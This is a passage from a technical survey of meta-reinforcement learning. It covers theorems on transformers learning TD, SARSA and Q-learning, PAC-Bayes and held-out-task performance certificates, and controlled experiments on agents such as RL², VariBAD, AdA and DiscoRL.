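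The layer is trained to match a teacher, an ordinary program that computes the correct SARSA update, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The paper's theorem states that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges exponentially fast to weights that perform SARSA. Rewards and features must be bounded, and the training tasks must be varied enough that any error in the weights shows up in the loss. The weights must also start near a solution, and a rough calculation from the theorem's constants puts the limit for the paper's own experiment at a distance of a few thousandths at most. Training in that experiment started from small random weights, at a distance of about 4.6, and still recovered the predicted structure almost perfectly, so the theorem does not explain why it worked.

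Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, study Q-learning, which can improve on the policy that collected its data because it evaluates the best next action instead of the one taken. Their two-layer network has a softmax layer that averages over the possible next actions, with weights that favour the highest values, and a linear layer that performs the update. A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours the best action, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the result becomes ordinary Q-learning.

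They too train on a teacher's updates and prove convergence from a nearby start, this time for gradient descent with steps of finite size. For a fixed step size, the worst-case number of steps grows like $\tau^{-5}$ as the temperature $\tau$ falls. If one of two actions is better by 0.2, it gets 73% of the weight at $\tau=0.2$ and 98% at $\tau=0.05$. Under this scaling, the lower temperature requires $4^5=1{,}024$ times as many steps. In the experiments, the learned weights fell short of their targets at low temperatures when the training budget was fixed, which agrees with the direction of the scaling. The proof allows only six blocks of weights to vary and uses exact gradients rather than minibatches.

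| Work | Architecture | Training objective | Assumptions on tasks | What the theorem covers | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallah and colleagues | Any sufficiently smooth policy | Return after estimated gradient steps | Finite set; bounded rewards | Learning: reaches a stationary point | Return after adaptation in navigation and locomotion |
| Lin and colleagues | Transformer with ReLU attention | Likelihood of the expert's actions | Same distribution in training and test; bounded rewards | Representation; generalisation if training finds the optimum | Regret on new bandit tasks |
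| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Linear attention | TD on many tasks | Random evaluation problems | Representation; an invariant set for one layer | Learned weights; value error as context grows |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Linear attention, shared weights, infinite depth | TD or observed returns | Prompt contains exact dynamics | Representation; zero expected update at the TD weights | Learned weights; value error on new chains |
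| Zhao and colleagues | Linear attention, fixed encoder | Auxiliary quadratic objective | Varied dynamics; data from every state | Representation; learning of some weights from any start | Recovery of weights; learned encoders |
| Liang and Lai | One layer of linear attention | Match to a teacher's SARSA or actor-critic update | Bounded and varied | Representation; learning from a nearby start | Learned weights; return on 100 new MDPs |
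| Mo and colleagues | One softmax and one linear layer | Match to a teacher's Q-learning update | Bounded and varied | Representation; learning from a nearby start | Learned weights; return on new small MDPs |

### What a learned algorithm does on new tasks

Implementing an exact algorithm is an indirect way for a network to generalise. If a network performs SARSA for every possible prompt, it does so on every new task, including tasks unlike any in training. Liang and Lai tested this with a transformer trained only on random MDPs with nine states and four actions. With its weights frozen, the transformer learned the shortest safe path along a cliff, and its results matched the teacher's to two decimal places.

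The drawback is that the agent learns no faster than its teacher algorithm. SARSA contains no information about the task distribution, so on the half circle it would have to find the goal by chance, even after meta-training on thousands of goals. A Bayes-optimal policy goes straight to the arc because it has learned that the goals lie there. Meta-training is meant to provide that kind of knowledge, which may no longer hold when the distribution changes. The theorems on TD, SARSA and Q-learning explain how a network can acquire a general-purpose algorithm, but not how well it learns to exploit what its training tasks have in common.

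The theorems also concern much simpler networks than those in use. In Liang and Lai's additional experiments, a single softmax head failed to match the teacher, although two ReLU heads succeeded. The actor-critic layer also needs precomputed derivatives of the policy in its prompt, and when Liang and Lai replaced these with raw features, it no longer recovered the exact update. None of the convergence results covers a deep softmax transformer that trains on its own returns and must learn what to estimate and how to explore from raw experience.

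## Bounds computed for one trained agent

Someone who already has a trained agent does not need a theorem about the method that produced it. They can rely instead on a certificate, which is a numerical bound computed for that agent from data on its performance. A certificate does not explain the performance. Suppose one agent on the half circle works out where the goal could be, while another sweeps along the arc and stops at the first reward. If they score the same on the same test goals, they get the same certificate. The certificate also gives no grounds for expecting a retrained agent to do as well, or for expecting either agent to cope with a different arc.

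### A bound from held-out tasks

The simplest certificate needs only a test. The tester freezes the agent's weights, draws $n$ new tasks from $p(M)$, runs a trial on each and rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1. On the half circle, this means dividing by 120. The scores are then independent, and their expected value $\mu$ is the agent's expected performance on a new task. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, limits the error of the average score $\bar X$:

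$$\Pr\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1.844}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 0.61 for 5 test tasks, 0.19 for 50 and 0.04 for 1,000. If an agent averages 0.8 on five test tasks, its true average could be anywhere from 0.19 to 1. With 50 tasks, the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99. As with a test set for an image classifier, the size of the network doesn't affect the margin, and neither does the number of training tasks.

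A user who only wants a lower limit can replace $\ln(2/0.05)$ with $\ln(1/0.05)$, which reduces the half-widths to 0.55, 0.17 and 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality is also wasteful when scores are close to 0 or 1. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, state a sharper alternative. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mu$ is no lower than the smallest $q$ for which

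$$\bar X\ln\frac{\bar X}{q}+(1-\bar X)\ln\frac{1-\bar X}{1-q}\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If an agent scores perfectly on every task, the left side is $\ln(1/q)$, so the limit is $\delta^{1/n}$. After 50 perfect scores, this guarantees an average score of at least 0.94, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 0.83.

These bounds depend on drawing the test tasks at random. Suppose an agent fails on one quarter of the arc and succeeds everywhere else, so its true success rate is 75%. A tester who picks 1,000 goals by hand, all from the other three quarters, would calculate an interval from 0.96 to 1. Adding more goals chosen the same way would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude the true rate.

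Reusing the test tasks for tuning causes a different problem, because the agent a developer selects may have scored well by chance. If 20 agents each succeed on half of all tasks, independently of one another, and the developer tests them all on the same five tasks, there is a 47% chance that at least one succeeds on all five. The developer would then keep that agent, although it is no better than the others. If the number of candidates, $G$, is fixed in advance, the union bound corrects for this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/G$. With 20 candidates and 50 tasks, the half-width rises from 0.19 to 0.26. But if the developer looks at each result before deciding what to try next, it is hard to say what $G$ should be, and the safest remedy is a fresh set of tasks.

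### PAC-Bayes certificates across tasks

Held-out tasks cannot also serve as training tasks, which is a drawback when tasks are few. PAC-Bayes bounds use the same tasks for training and for computing the bound, but the divergence term loosens them. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied this idea to robots by treating each environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, as one independent sample. The environment includes every source of randomness, even the starting position, so running a policy in it produces one loss between 0 and 1. This loss replaces the error on a labelled example in the PAC-Bayes inequality. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the bound uses only the run's total loss.

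Training minimises the bound itself. Using 1,000 simulated environments, Majumdar and colleagues certified that a ground robot would avoid collisions in 87.9% of new ones on average. Using 2,000 training objects, they certified a success rate of 70.6% for a robot arm that grasps objects. A small drone had a certified success rate of 88.6% and succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. These flights are consistent with the certificate but are too few to confirm it. By the sharper inequality above, 18 successes in 20 guarantee a rate of only about 67%. The certificate also comes from simulated environments, so it does not strictly cover real ones.

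These policies must perform well in a new environment without exploring it first. Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, added adaptation. Their method, PAC-BUS, learns a distribution over a network's starting weights from a set of training tasks. In each task, gradient descent adapts the network to a few labelled examples. The bound on the expected loss in a new task is the usual PAC-Bayes bound, with training tasks in place of examples, plus a stability term $\beta$, which limits how much the adapted network's loss can change when one of the task's examples changes. This term is needed because the training loss includes the examples to which the network has just adapted. A few small gradient steps keep $\beta$ low, so the bound is lower for starting weights from which the network adapts quickly.

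To their knowledge, Farid and Majumdar were the first to publish numerical values for a meta-learning bound. On a toy problem of classifying points in a disc, their bound was 0.221 for a test loss of 0.166, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier bounds gave 0.342 and 1.054 on the same problem, and the second is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. On Mini-Wiki, where the network matches sentences to Wikipedia articles, their bound was 0.50 for a loss of 0.39. On Omniglot, a larger benchmark of handwritten characters, their bound was vacuous, partly because deep convolutional networks have so many weights that the divergence becomes large. All the experiments involved classification, and the paper mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible application.

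### Certificates from the steps of a trajectory

Other certificates use the individual steps of a trajectory, which are not independent. A simulated robot that is tipping over at one step will probably be on the ground a few steps later, so 500 steps contain much less information than 500 independent samples. A bound that treated the steps as independent would be too optimistic.

Tasdighi and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping only some of the states that a frozen policy visits over 100 episodes. They train a network to predict the discounted return from each of these states, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the network's prediction error. They split the data into up to six parts and use the posterior learned from earlier parts as the prior for the next. On the hardest of five simulated robots, splitting the data six ways gave bounds about as tight as simpler PAC-Bayes bounds computed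 from twice the data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bound and the actual test error was above 0.9 on almost every robot.

Thinning makes the samples less dependent but not fully independent, so the guarantee is probably only approximate. The bound also measures how predictable the returns are, not how high they are. A policy that falls over at the first step of every episode could get a very good bound because its returns are easy to predict.

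Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound the return itself and include the dependence in the formula. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, changing the reward at step $h$ of one of $n$ trajectories changes the average return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}R_{\max}/n$. For independent steps, a standard inequality by McDiarmid turns the sum of the squares of these limits into a bound on the error of the average. For a Markov chain, a later result by Paulin multiplies that sum by a mixing time $\tau$, which measures how many steps the chain takes to forget where it started. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected return of a policy drawn from the posterior $Q$ is at least the estimated return minus

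$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\tau\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2T}}{n(1-\gamma^2)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)} .$$

The experiments use $n=100$, $T=500$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, so the largest possible return is about $99R_{\max}$. With a mixing time of 100 steps and a divergence of zero, the margin would be about 12% of that maximum. A divergence of 100 would raise it to 72%, and a divergence above about 194 would make the bound vacuous.

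The trajectories are independent, so one could also treat each as a single sample, as Majumdar and colleagues do. With these settings, the same proof would then give the same margin as the formula with $\tau=196$. Using the mixing time therefore tightens the bound only if the chain mixes in fewer than about 196 steps.

### How PB-SAC trains with its own bound

Zitouni and colleagues built this bound into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) together with a network that estimates the value of its actions (the critic). In their version, PB-SAC, the posterior is a Gaussian distribution centred on the actor's current weights. Most of the training is ordinary SAC, but every 20,000 steps the algorithm does the following:

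- It collects 100 new trajectories and estimates the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades.
- It adjusts the centre and width of the posterior to improve the bound on some of these trajectories, then computes the certificate on the rest.
- It freezes the actor while the critic adjusts to the new posterior.

The algorithm also explores by drawing several policies from the posterior and following the one the critic rates highest. The prior gradually moves towards the posterior, which stops the divergence from growing too large.

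The tests used four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Zitouni and colleagues report the certified returns only as curves. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and kept tightening as the policy improved. On Hopper, it took longer to become informative. On Ant, it remained informative and became more conservative when performance temporarily dropped. PB-SAC earned about as much reward as SAC on Ant and more on HalfCheetah and Hopper. However, the certificates require up to 2.5 million additional simulated steps during a run of a million training steps. The published pseudocode does not count these additional steps, so the comparison of learning speed probably leaves them out.

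The guarantee also depends on the estimate of the mixing time. Overestimating it only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the bound tighter than is justified. Zitouni and colleagues also assume that rewards stay within the required limits after they are multiplied by importance weights, which correct for the difference between the policy that collected a trajectory and the one under evaluation. Because a weight multiplies the whole return, changing a single late step could have a much larger effect than the proof allows.

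The certificate covers only new trajectories of the task on which the agent trained. Running longer trials would not be enough to extend it to meta-RL. On the half circle, the goal is fixed throughout a trial, so the chain stays in one task however long the trial runs.

### Few-shot identification of linear systems

Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study many related tasks, but none involves choosing actions. Each task is a system whose state changes according to $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\text{noise}$, where the matrix $A$ is unknown. The method learns a prior over $A$ from training systems. Given a short trajectory from a new system, it updates the prior by Bayes' rule and predicts the states that follow.

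The theorem concerns a single trajectory of $T$ steps and a prior $P$ that does not depend on it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average expected loss in predicting each next state, given the history up to that point, is at most

$$\text{observed loss}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda T}+\frac{\lambda v}{2},\qquad0<\lambda\le1 .$$

This bound does not require a mixing time, because the difference between the expected and the actual next loss averages zero given the history, and such differences tend to cancel out over time even when the steps are dependent. The user must instead supply $v$, a limit on how strongly the losses fluctuate, and the bound is invalid if $v$ is too small.

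The training objective averages the observed loss and divergence terms from this bound over the training systems, with $\lambda=1$. It also adds penalties, which are not part of the theorem, to keep the prior well scaled and discourage unstable average dynamics. Training fits the prior to the same trajectories on which it measures the loss, which violates the theorem's condition on the prior. The condition holds for a new system because the prior is fixed by then. Huang and Michailidis say that the theorem only motivates the objective, and they leave for future work how well a learned prior generalises to new systems.

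Even for a new system, the bound on later predictions includes the actual error of those predictions, so nobody can compute it in advance. Two observed transitions in a 50-dimensional system leave at least 48 directions unexplored. Systems that differ only in those directions produce the same data, so any guarantee about those directions has to come from the prior. When the observed data cover the relevant directions, a modified bound does not include the later errors. For stable systems with enough data, this bound is at least 26 times the unavoidable error from noise.

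The evidence for transfer is therefore experimental. After training on 100 stable 50-dimensional systems, the method estimated the matrices of new systems with a squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.84 for ridge regression fitted to each system separately. But the two methods had almost identical errors in predicting the next five states, at 0.0257 and 0.0258.

### Cost, tightness and coverage

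| Approach | Quantity bounded | Tightness | Main assumptions | Cost | Covers new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Average score of the frozen agent | ±0.19 with 50 tasks, ±0.04 with 1,000 | Random, unused test tasks; bounded scores | Tasks that training cannot use | Yes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Average cost of policies drawn from the posterior | Certified success of 70.6% to 88.6% | Independent environments; prior fixed in advance | Repeated simulation of 1,000 or more environments | Yes, without prior exploration |
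| PAC-BUS | Loss after adaptation | 0.22 for a loss of 0.17; vacuous on Omniglot | Stable adaptation; independent examples | Several weeks of cloud computing for all experiments | Yes, in classification |
| Tasdighi and colleagues | Error in predicting returns | Correlation with test error mostly above 0.9 for well-trained policies | Thinned samples treated as independent | 100 episodes, then about four minutes | No |
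| PB-SAC | Expected return | Informative, but shown only as curves | Mixing time not underestimated; bounded weighted rewards | Up to 50,000 extra steps per certificate | No |
| Huang and Michailidis | Prediction error on one trajectory | At least 26 times the noise without later data | Known limit on fluctuations in the loss | Low; exact formulas for adaptation | No |

None of the PAC-Bayes works in the table computes a certificate for a meta-RL agent, although the mathematics is available. Each training task can count as one sample, with the rescaled return of a whole trial as its score. The term $\beta$ is unnecessary, because the agent earns this return while it adapts. With 100 training tasks and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes margin would be

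$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln400}{200}} .$$

At a divergence of zero, the PAC-Bayes margin from 100 training tasks is 0.17, the same as the one-sided margin from 50 held-out tasks. Any real training makes the PAC-Bayes margin larger, so someone with 100 tasks gets a smaller margin by training on half of them and testing on the rest. The PAC-Bayes certificate gives a better guarantee only if the extra 50 training tasks raise the agent's average score by more than the difference between the two margins, which is 0.11 at a divergence of 10.

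## What controlled experiments on trained agents found

A test on held-out tasks measures how well an agent performs. To find out how it adapts, or what would make it adapt better, researchers have to control the tasks and change one factor at a time. The results are easiest to interpret when the problems are simple enough that researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal policy and compare the trained agent with it.

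### Agents compared with the Bayes-optimal policy

Ortega et al. (2019) argued that an agent with memory becomes Bayes-optimal if meta-training fully optimises it. They also predicted that its memory would track the task's sufficient statistics, the few numbers that contain everything relevant in the history. For a coin with an unknown bias, these are the numbers of heads and tails so far. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested both predictions.

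The experiments used ten prediction problems, such as giving the probability that the next toss is heads, and four bandits with two actions. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a newly drawn coin or bandit. The optimal bandit policy comes from Gittins indices, which rate each action by its expected reward and by the value of learning more about it. The agents were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with ten training runs for each problem.

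After training, the networks' predictions were nearly identical to the optimal ones, and their bandit returns almost matched the optimal policy's. The runs differed early in training but all converged on the same behaviour, which persisted in longer episodes of 30 steps. Networks without a recurrent memory, which received only the last few steps as input, did much worse when that window was short. The optimal solution is therefore a good guide to a trained network's behaviour only if the network has enough memory to represent that solution.

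Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal computations by training a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checking whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the LSTM's states into those of the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, the Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, and with a uniform prior it gives heads a probability of 3/5. The LSTM may be in a different state after each sequence, and the translation network cannot determine which one from the Bayes-optimal agent's state.

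On the bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs could often be mapped to those of a Bayesian agent about as well as the states of trained LSTMs could. A random recurrent network probably ends up in a different state after each history, which preserves all the information without training. Matching states are therefore weak evidence of a Bayesian mechanism unless the outputs match too.

The experiment supports Ortega and co-authors' prediction about what successful training produces. It did not test generalisation from a limited number of tasks, because each agent trained on at least 500,000 episodes, each with a new task.

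### Whether transformers perform Thompson sampling

In theory, given unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of Lee and colleagues should instead learn Thompson sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained transformers do this on three kinds of bandit in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*. They derived two conditions that any Thompson sampler must meet.

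One condition is that the choice depends only on the sufficient statistics. If an action earned 1, 0 and 1 in one history and 0, 1 and 1 in another, the action probabilities must be the same after both. Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting histories by reward and comparing the transformer's output before and after. When rewards were not limited to 0 and 1, they also replaced each action's rewards with values close to their average that kept the relevant totals the same. Each test used 5,000 random bandits, with histories of 25 to 500 steps.

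The original transformer failed every test. The largest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as big) was about 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-300}$. A redesigned transformer that cannot detect the order of its inputs necessarily passed the sorting test, but it still failed when the rewards changed.

These p-values are strong evidence that the differences are real, but they do not measure their size. With 5,000 pairs of histories, an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations in one action's probability gives a p-value of about 0.0004. Sorted histories are also very unlike the training data, in which high and low rewards are mixed together. A transformer could be close to Thompson sampling on typical histories and still fail this test.

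The other condition, the martingale property, applies as the history grows. If the model gives an action a probability of 60% now, its later probabilities must also average 60% over continuations that the model itself generates. Otherwise the current probability leaves out something that the history already implies. The original transformer predicts only actions and cannot generate continuations, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards.

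One variant predicts the best action together with that action's reward. It failed every martingale test, but this is not good evidence against it, because even perfect training would produce a failure. Suppose action A is known to succeed half the time, and the success rate of action B is uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that B is better is 0.5. This variant learns the rewards of B in cases where B is the best action, and in those cases B succeeds 75% of the time on average. One simulated success raises the probability that B is better to 0.75, and one failure lowers it to 0.25. If the simulation tries B, the average is therefore

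$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.625$$

instead of 0.5.

The other variant learns to continue recorded runs of Thompson sampling and does not have this flaw. It failed 78 of 80 martingale tests, each starting from a single fixed history, but its regret on bandits with Gaussian rewards was very close to that of Thompson sampling. Near-optimal returns are therefore poor evidence for a particular mechanism. Chen and colleagues took the idea for the test from Falck and co-authors, who found in 2024 that in-context learning in several language models, including GPT-4, also violated the martingale property.

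The results of the two bandit studies are compatible. Mikulik and colleagues mainly measured how much reward or accuracy the agents lost, and found almost no loss. When they examined the agents' internal states, they too suspected that the network had not fully learned to ignore the order of its observations.

### Overfitting to a limited set of levels

Bandit tasks are easy to generate in any number, but more complex tasks may be scarce. Alver and Precup (*A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) varied the number of training tasks in two video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels from random seeds. In Heist, the agent collects keys to open doors and reach a gem. In their modified version of Coinrun, it must find a coin at the far left or far right of the level while avoiding fatal hazards. Each trial consisted of two episodes on the same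 level, so a good agent would explore in the first and go straight to the target in the second.

Agents trained with RL² learned to do this on new levels, but only if they had trained on enough others. Alver and Precup used between 10 and 100,000 training levels, with three runs for each setting. Closing the generalisation gap took about 10,000 levels, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning on these games. The gap was large at 200 and 500 levels, the numbers Procgen's designers recommend for its easy and regular modes. It was smaller in Heist, but only because the agents did poorly on the training levels too.

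The total amount of training stayed the same, at 100 million steps in the regular mode. That is 10 million steps per level with 10 levels and 1,000 with 100,000 levels. More levels closed the gap even though the agent spent far less time on each, as one would expect if the task is the unit of sampling. The result also shows how pessimistic the theorems are. The bound of Tamar and colleagues requires hundreds of millions of tasks for a problem with five states, while 10,000 were enough for games that the agent sees as images. When Rimon and colleagues added density estimation to VariBAD, 40 goals were enough on the half circle.

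The difficulty of the training levels also mattered. Agents trained on 100,000 easy levels generalised to levels of mixed difficulty in Heist but not in Coinrun. Alver and Precup attribute this to the risk of exploring. An agent can wander around Heist safely, but in Coinrun random exploration can kill it before it learns anything useful for the second episode. Training only on hard levels could prevent agents from learning at all.

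All of these results come from RL², because it was the only algorithm that Alver and Precup managed to train. Of three other methods, one learned very little, one needed too much memory and one was too slow. They left out MAML because earlier work had found it too computationally demanding for problems with high-dimensional inputs.

### Updating the weights on unfamiliar tasks

New levels of the same game are still in-distribution. Xiong and colleagues also tested agents on tasks outside the training distribution, including several with simulated robots. One group learned to run at speeds within a narrow band and then had to run at speeds from another band, sometimes backwards. Others had to switch from matching a speed to running as far as possible in one direction, or from a two-legged robot to a four-legged one. As before, a score of 0 means no better than an untrained network and 1 means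 as good as training from scratch.

| Method | Navigation with distance-based reward | New speeds | From speed to direction | From one robot to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

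In these problems, methods that count as consistent in theory mostly recovered, and the others did not. On the navigation problem, the agents with fixed weights did worse than an untrained network, presumably because they kept heading for where the goals had been in training. Updating the weights helped in every case, and VariBAD then did about as well as MAML or better, except when the robot changed. Agents adapted better and faster when the new tasks were closer to the training tasks.

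A high score doesn't show that meta-training was useful, because an agent that forgot everything and learned the new task from scratch would score 1. The methods whose weights were updated also received far more experience of the new task than the few episodes in which RL² and VariBAD normally adapt. So the scores mainly show that updating the weights can undo the harm from training on the wrong tasks, if the agent has enough time and its exploration reaches the reward.

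Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) asked in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* whether meta-learning is necessary when new tasks are quite different from the training tasks. As an alternative, they trained a single policy on all the training tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning, then continued training it on the new task. They compared this with RL², PEARL (which infers a task vector from recent experience) and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML).

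The comparison covered three sets of problems:

- On Coinrun, agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then had two million steps on each of 20 new ones. Fine-tuning the ordinary policy worked best at every size. Reptile improved less and RL² did not improve at all.
- On RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, agents trained on ten tasks and were then given an eleventh, in five different splits. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and clearly better than PEARL or training from scratch.
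- On Atari, agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others. Results varied widely between games, and training from scratch was competitive with every method.

Mandi and colleagues used five random seeds on the first two and ten on Atari, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. They also cite similar findings by others, including one on the robotics benchmark Meta-World. However, their design suits fine-tuning. They assume that the agent can recognise each task from a single observation, so it has no hidden goal to discover, and two million steps give it plenty of practice. Alver and Precup had moved the coin because the original Coinrun requires no exploration, and in their version RL² learned to explore and then exploit. PEARL may have failed for a related reason. Mandi and colleagues suspect that its training tasks looked so different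 from one another that the network never needed to learn from its recent experience.

Their results are therefore good evidence about learning new skills through long practice, but weaker evidence about identifying a hidden task within a few episodes, which is what RL² and VariBAD are designed to do. Mandi and colleagues also note that ten training tasks may be too few for any method to learn representations that transfer.

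### The Adaptive Agent and its billions of tasks

Later work by DeepMind tested memory-based meta-learning on far more tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and rules for how objects change). For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they are close together. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent, which receives images of the world, has to experiment. It adapts in context, using a transformer's memory.

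The main single-agent version of AdA had a pool of 25 billion training tasks, each with one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds. On 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, additional attempts raised its score on more than 80%. If the test tasks were drawn independently and not used for tuning, the one-sided margin for 1,000 tasks is 4 percentage points, so the true share is at least about 76% with 95% confidence. Bauer and colleagues measured scores relative to a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks, because the Bayes-optimal return in XLand is unknown. A high score therefore means that AdA did nearly as well as the fine-tuned copy, which could still be well below the optimum.

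"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-made tasks. AdA's median score rose with repeated attempts at least as steeply as the players' did, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA failed on a few tasks that people could solve, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in the training tasks. Because people chose the 30 tasks rather than sampling them at random, the results do not support a statistical bound for any wider set of tasks.

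Bauer and colleagues then varied the main ingredients one at a time:

- **Task pool.** Agents with a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size with 200 million. The difference was larger for the bigger of two models and especially clear at the 20th percentile of the test scores, which suggests that large models are more prone to overfitting to a small pool.
- **Model size.** Performance rose steadily as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million weights, and more so when the agent had several attempts.
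- **Memory.** Scores kept rising as the transformer's effective memory grew from 600 to 4,200 steps. Five attempts take at most 1,500 steps, yet performance after five attempts still improved when the memory grew beyond 1,800. A plain recurrent network adapted much less well than a transformer of the same total size.
- **Choice of tasks.** Concentrating on tasks of suitable difficulty worked much better than drawing them uniformly from the pool.

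These comparisons used one random seed each, because Bauer and colleagues had seen little variation between seeds. The benefit of size also depended on starting models of all sizes by having them imitate a trained agent with 23 million weights. Without this step, a model with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million.

The task-pool results show that overfitting, which Alver and Precup also found, can remain a problem with hundreds of millions of tasks if the model is large enough, and that a broader pool reduces it. But the number of tasks overstates how much independent information a pool contains. The smaller pool's 200 million tasks are combinations of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, so they are not independent draws. The main agent also practised at most about 5% of its 25 billion tasks, because it trained for 100 billion steps and each attempt takes at least 75.

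The theorems on sample size assume that training tasks are drawn independently from the test distribution, so they do not apply to training with a curriculum like AdA's. That curriculum keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent seems to have most to gain and trains the agent on those. It made the agent considerably better.

AdA had mixed results when tested with histories unlike those in its training. It did better on later attempts when a trained teacher controlled the first one than it did without this demonstration, although its training had never included demonstrations. But agents trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. Bauer and colleagues had to train agents with up to 24 attempts to get improvement over longer periods, and a longer memory helped further.

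### A learned algorithm on new environments

AdA's outer loop trained a policy that adapts through its memory. An outer loop can instead learn the update rule that trains other networks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) was an early attempt at this. Mandi and colleagues report that its learned rule transferred from simple grid worlds to Atari but performed worse there than the best human-designed algorithms.

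DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger version, published in *Nature*. Its meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss the agent minimises. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. After training, some of these contained information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's future actions would be.

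Oh and colleagues first learned a reinforcement learning rule from 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections, Procgen and DMLab-30. They then learned a second rule from all three collections, 103 environments in total, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the learned rules, called DiscoRL, matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. DiscoRL also worked in environments whose observations and actions were very different from those in training, and it improved with more numerous and diverse training environments.

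DiscoRL provides some of the best evidence that meta-learning can transfer to unfamiliar problems, but it adapts more slowly than AdA. It trains a new agent in each environment, so it transfers a way of learning rather than a policy that can solve the problem within minutes. Theory offers little support for this transfer, because a loss produced by a learned network lacks even the weak guarantees that MAML has. The three environments reserved for the final test are also established benchmarks rather than random draws, and even three random draws would leave a margin of error of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

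It is also unclear how DiscoRL's approach compares with other ways of learning an algorithm. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between these methods. Hoppmann and Scholz see a related problem with large general-purpose models, which increasingly show abilities that used to require special training schemes. They argue that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether such a model has learned to learn.

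### Behaviour outside the tested tasks

Testing an agent on sampled tasks can bound how often it fails on other tasks from the same distribution, but not how badly it fails. At 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds on 1,000 random tasks could still fail on up to 0.3% of tasks from that distribution, and those failures might all involve one rare situation, such as needing the tool that AdA could not use. The test doesn't bound the failure rate on any other distribution.

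Knowing an agent's mechanism allows predictions about untested cases. If an LSTM counts heads and tails, its predictions should remain good in longer episodes, as they did at 30 steps. But the evidence for a mechanism also comes from samples. Mikulik and colleagues could compare internal states only along the histories they had generated, and they say the main difficulty in applying their method to more complex agents is covering the possible histories. Chen and colleagues' transformers could come close to Thompson sampling in regret while breaking its rules on altered histories.

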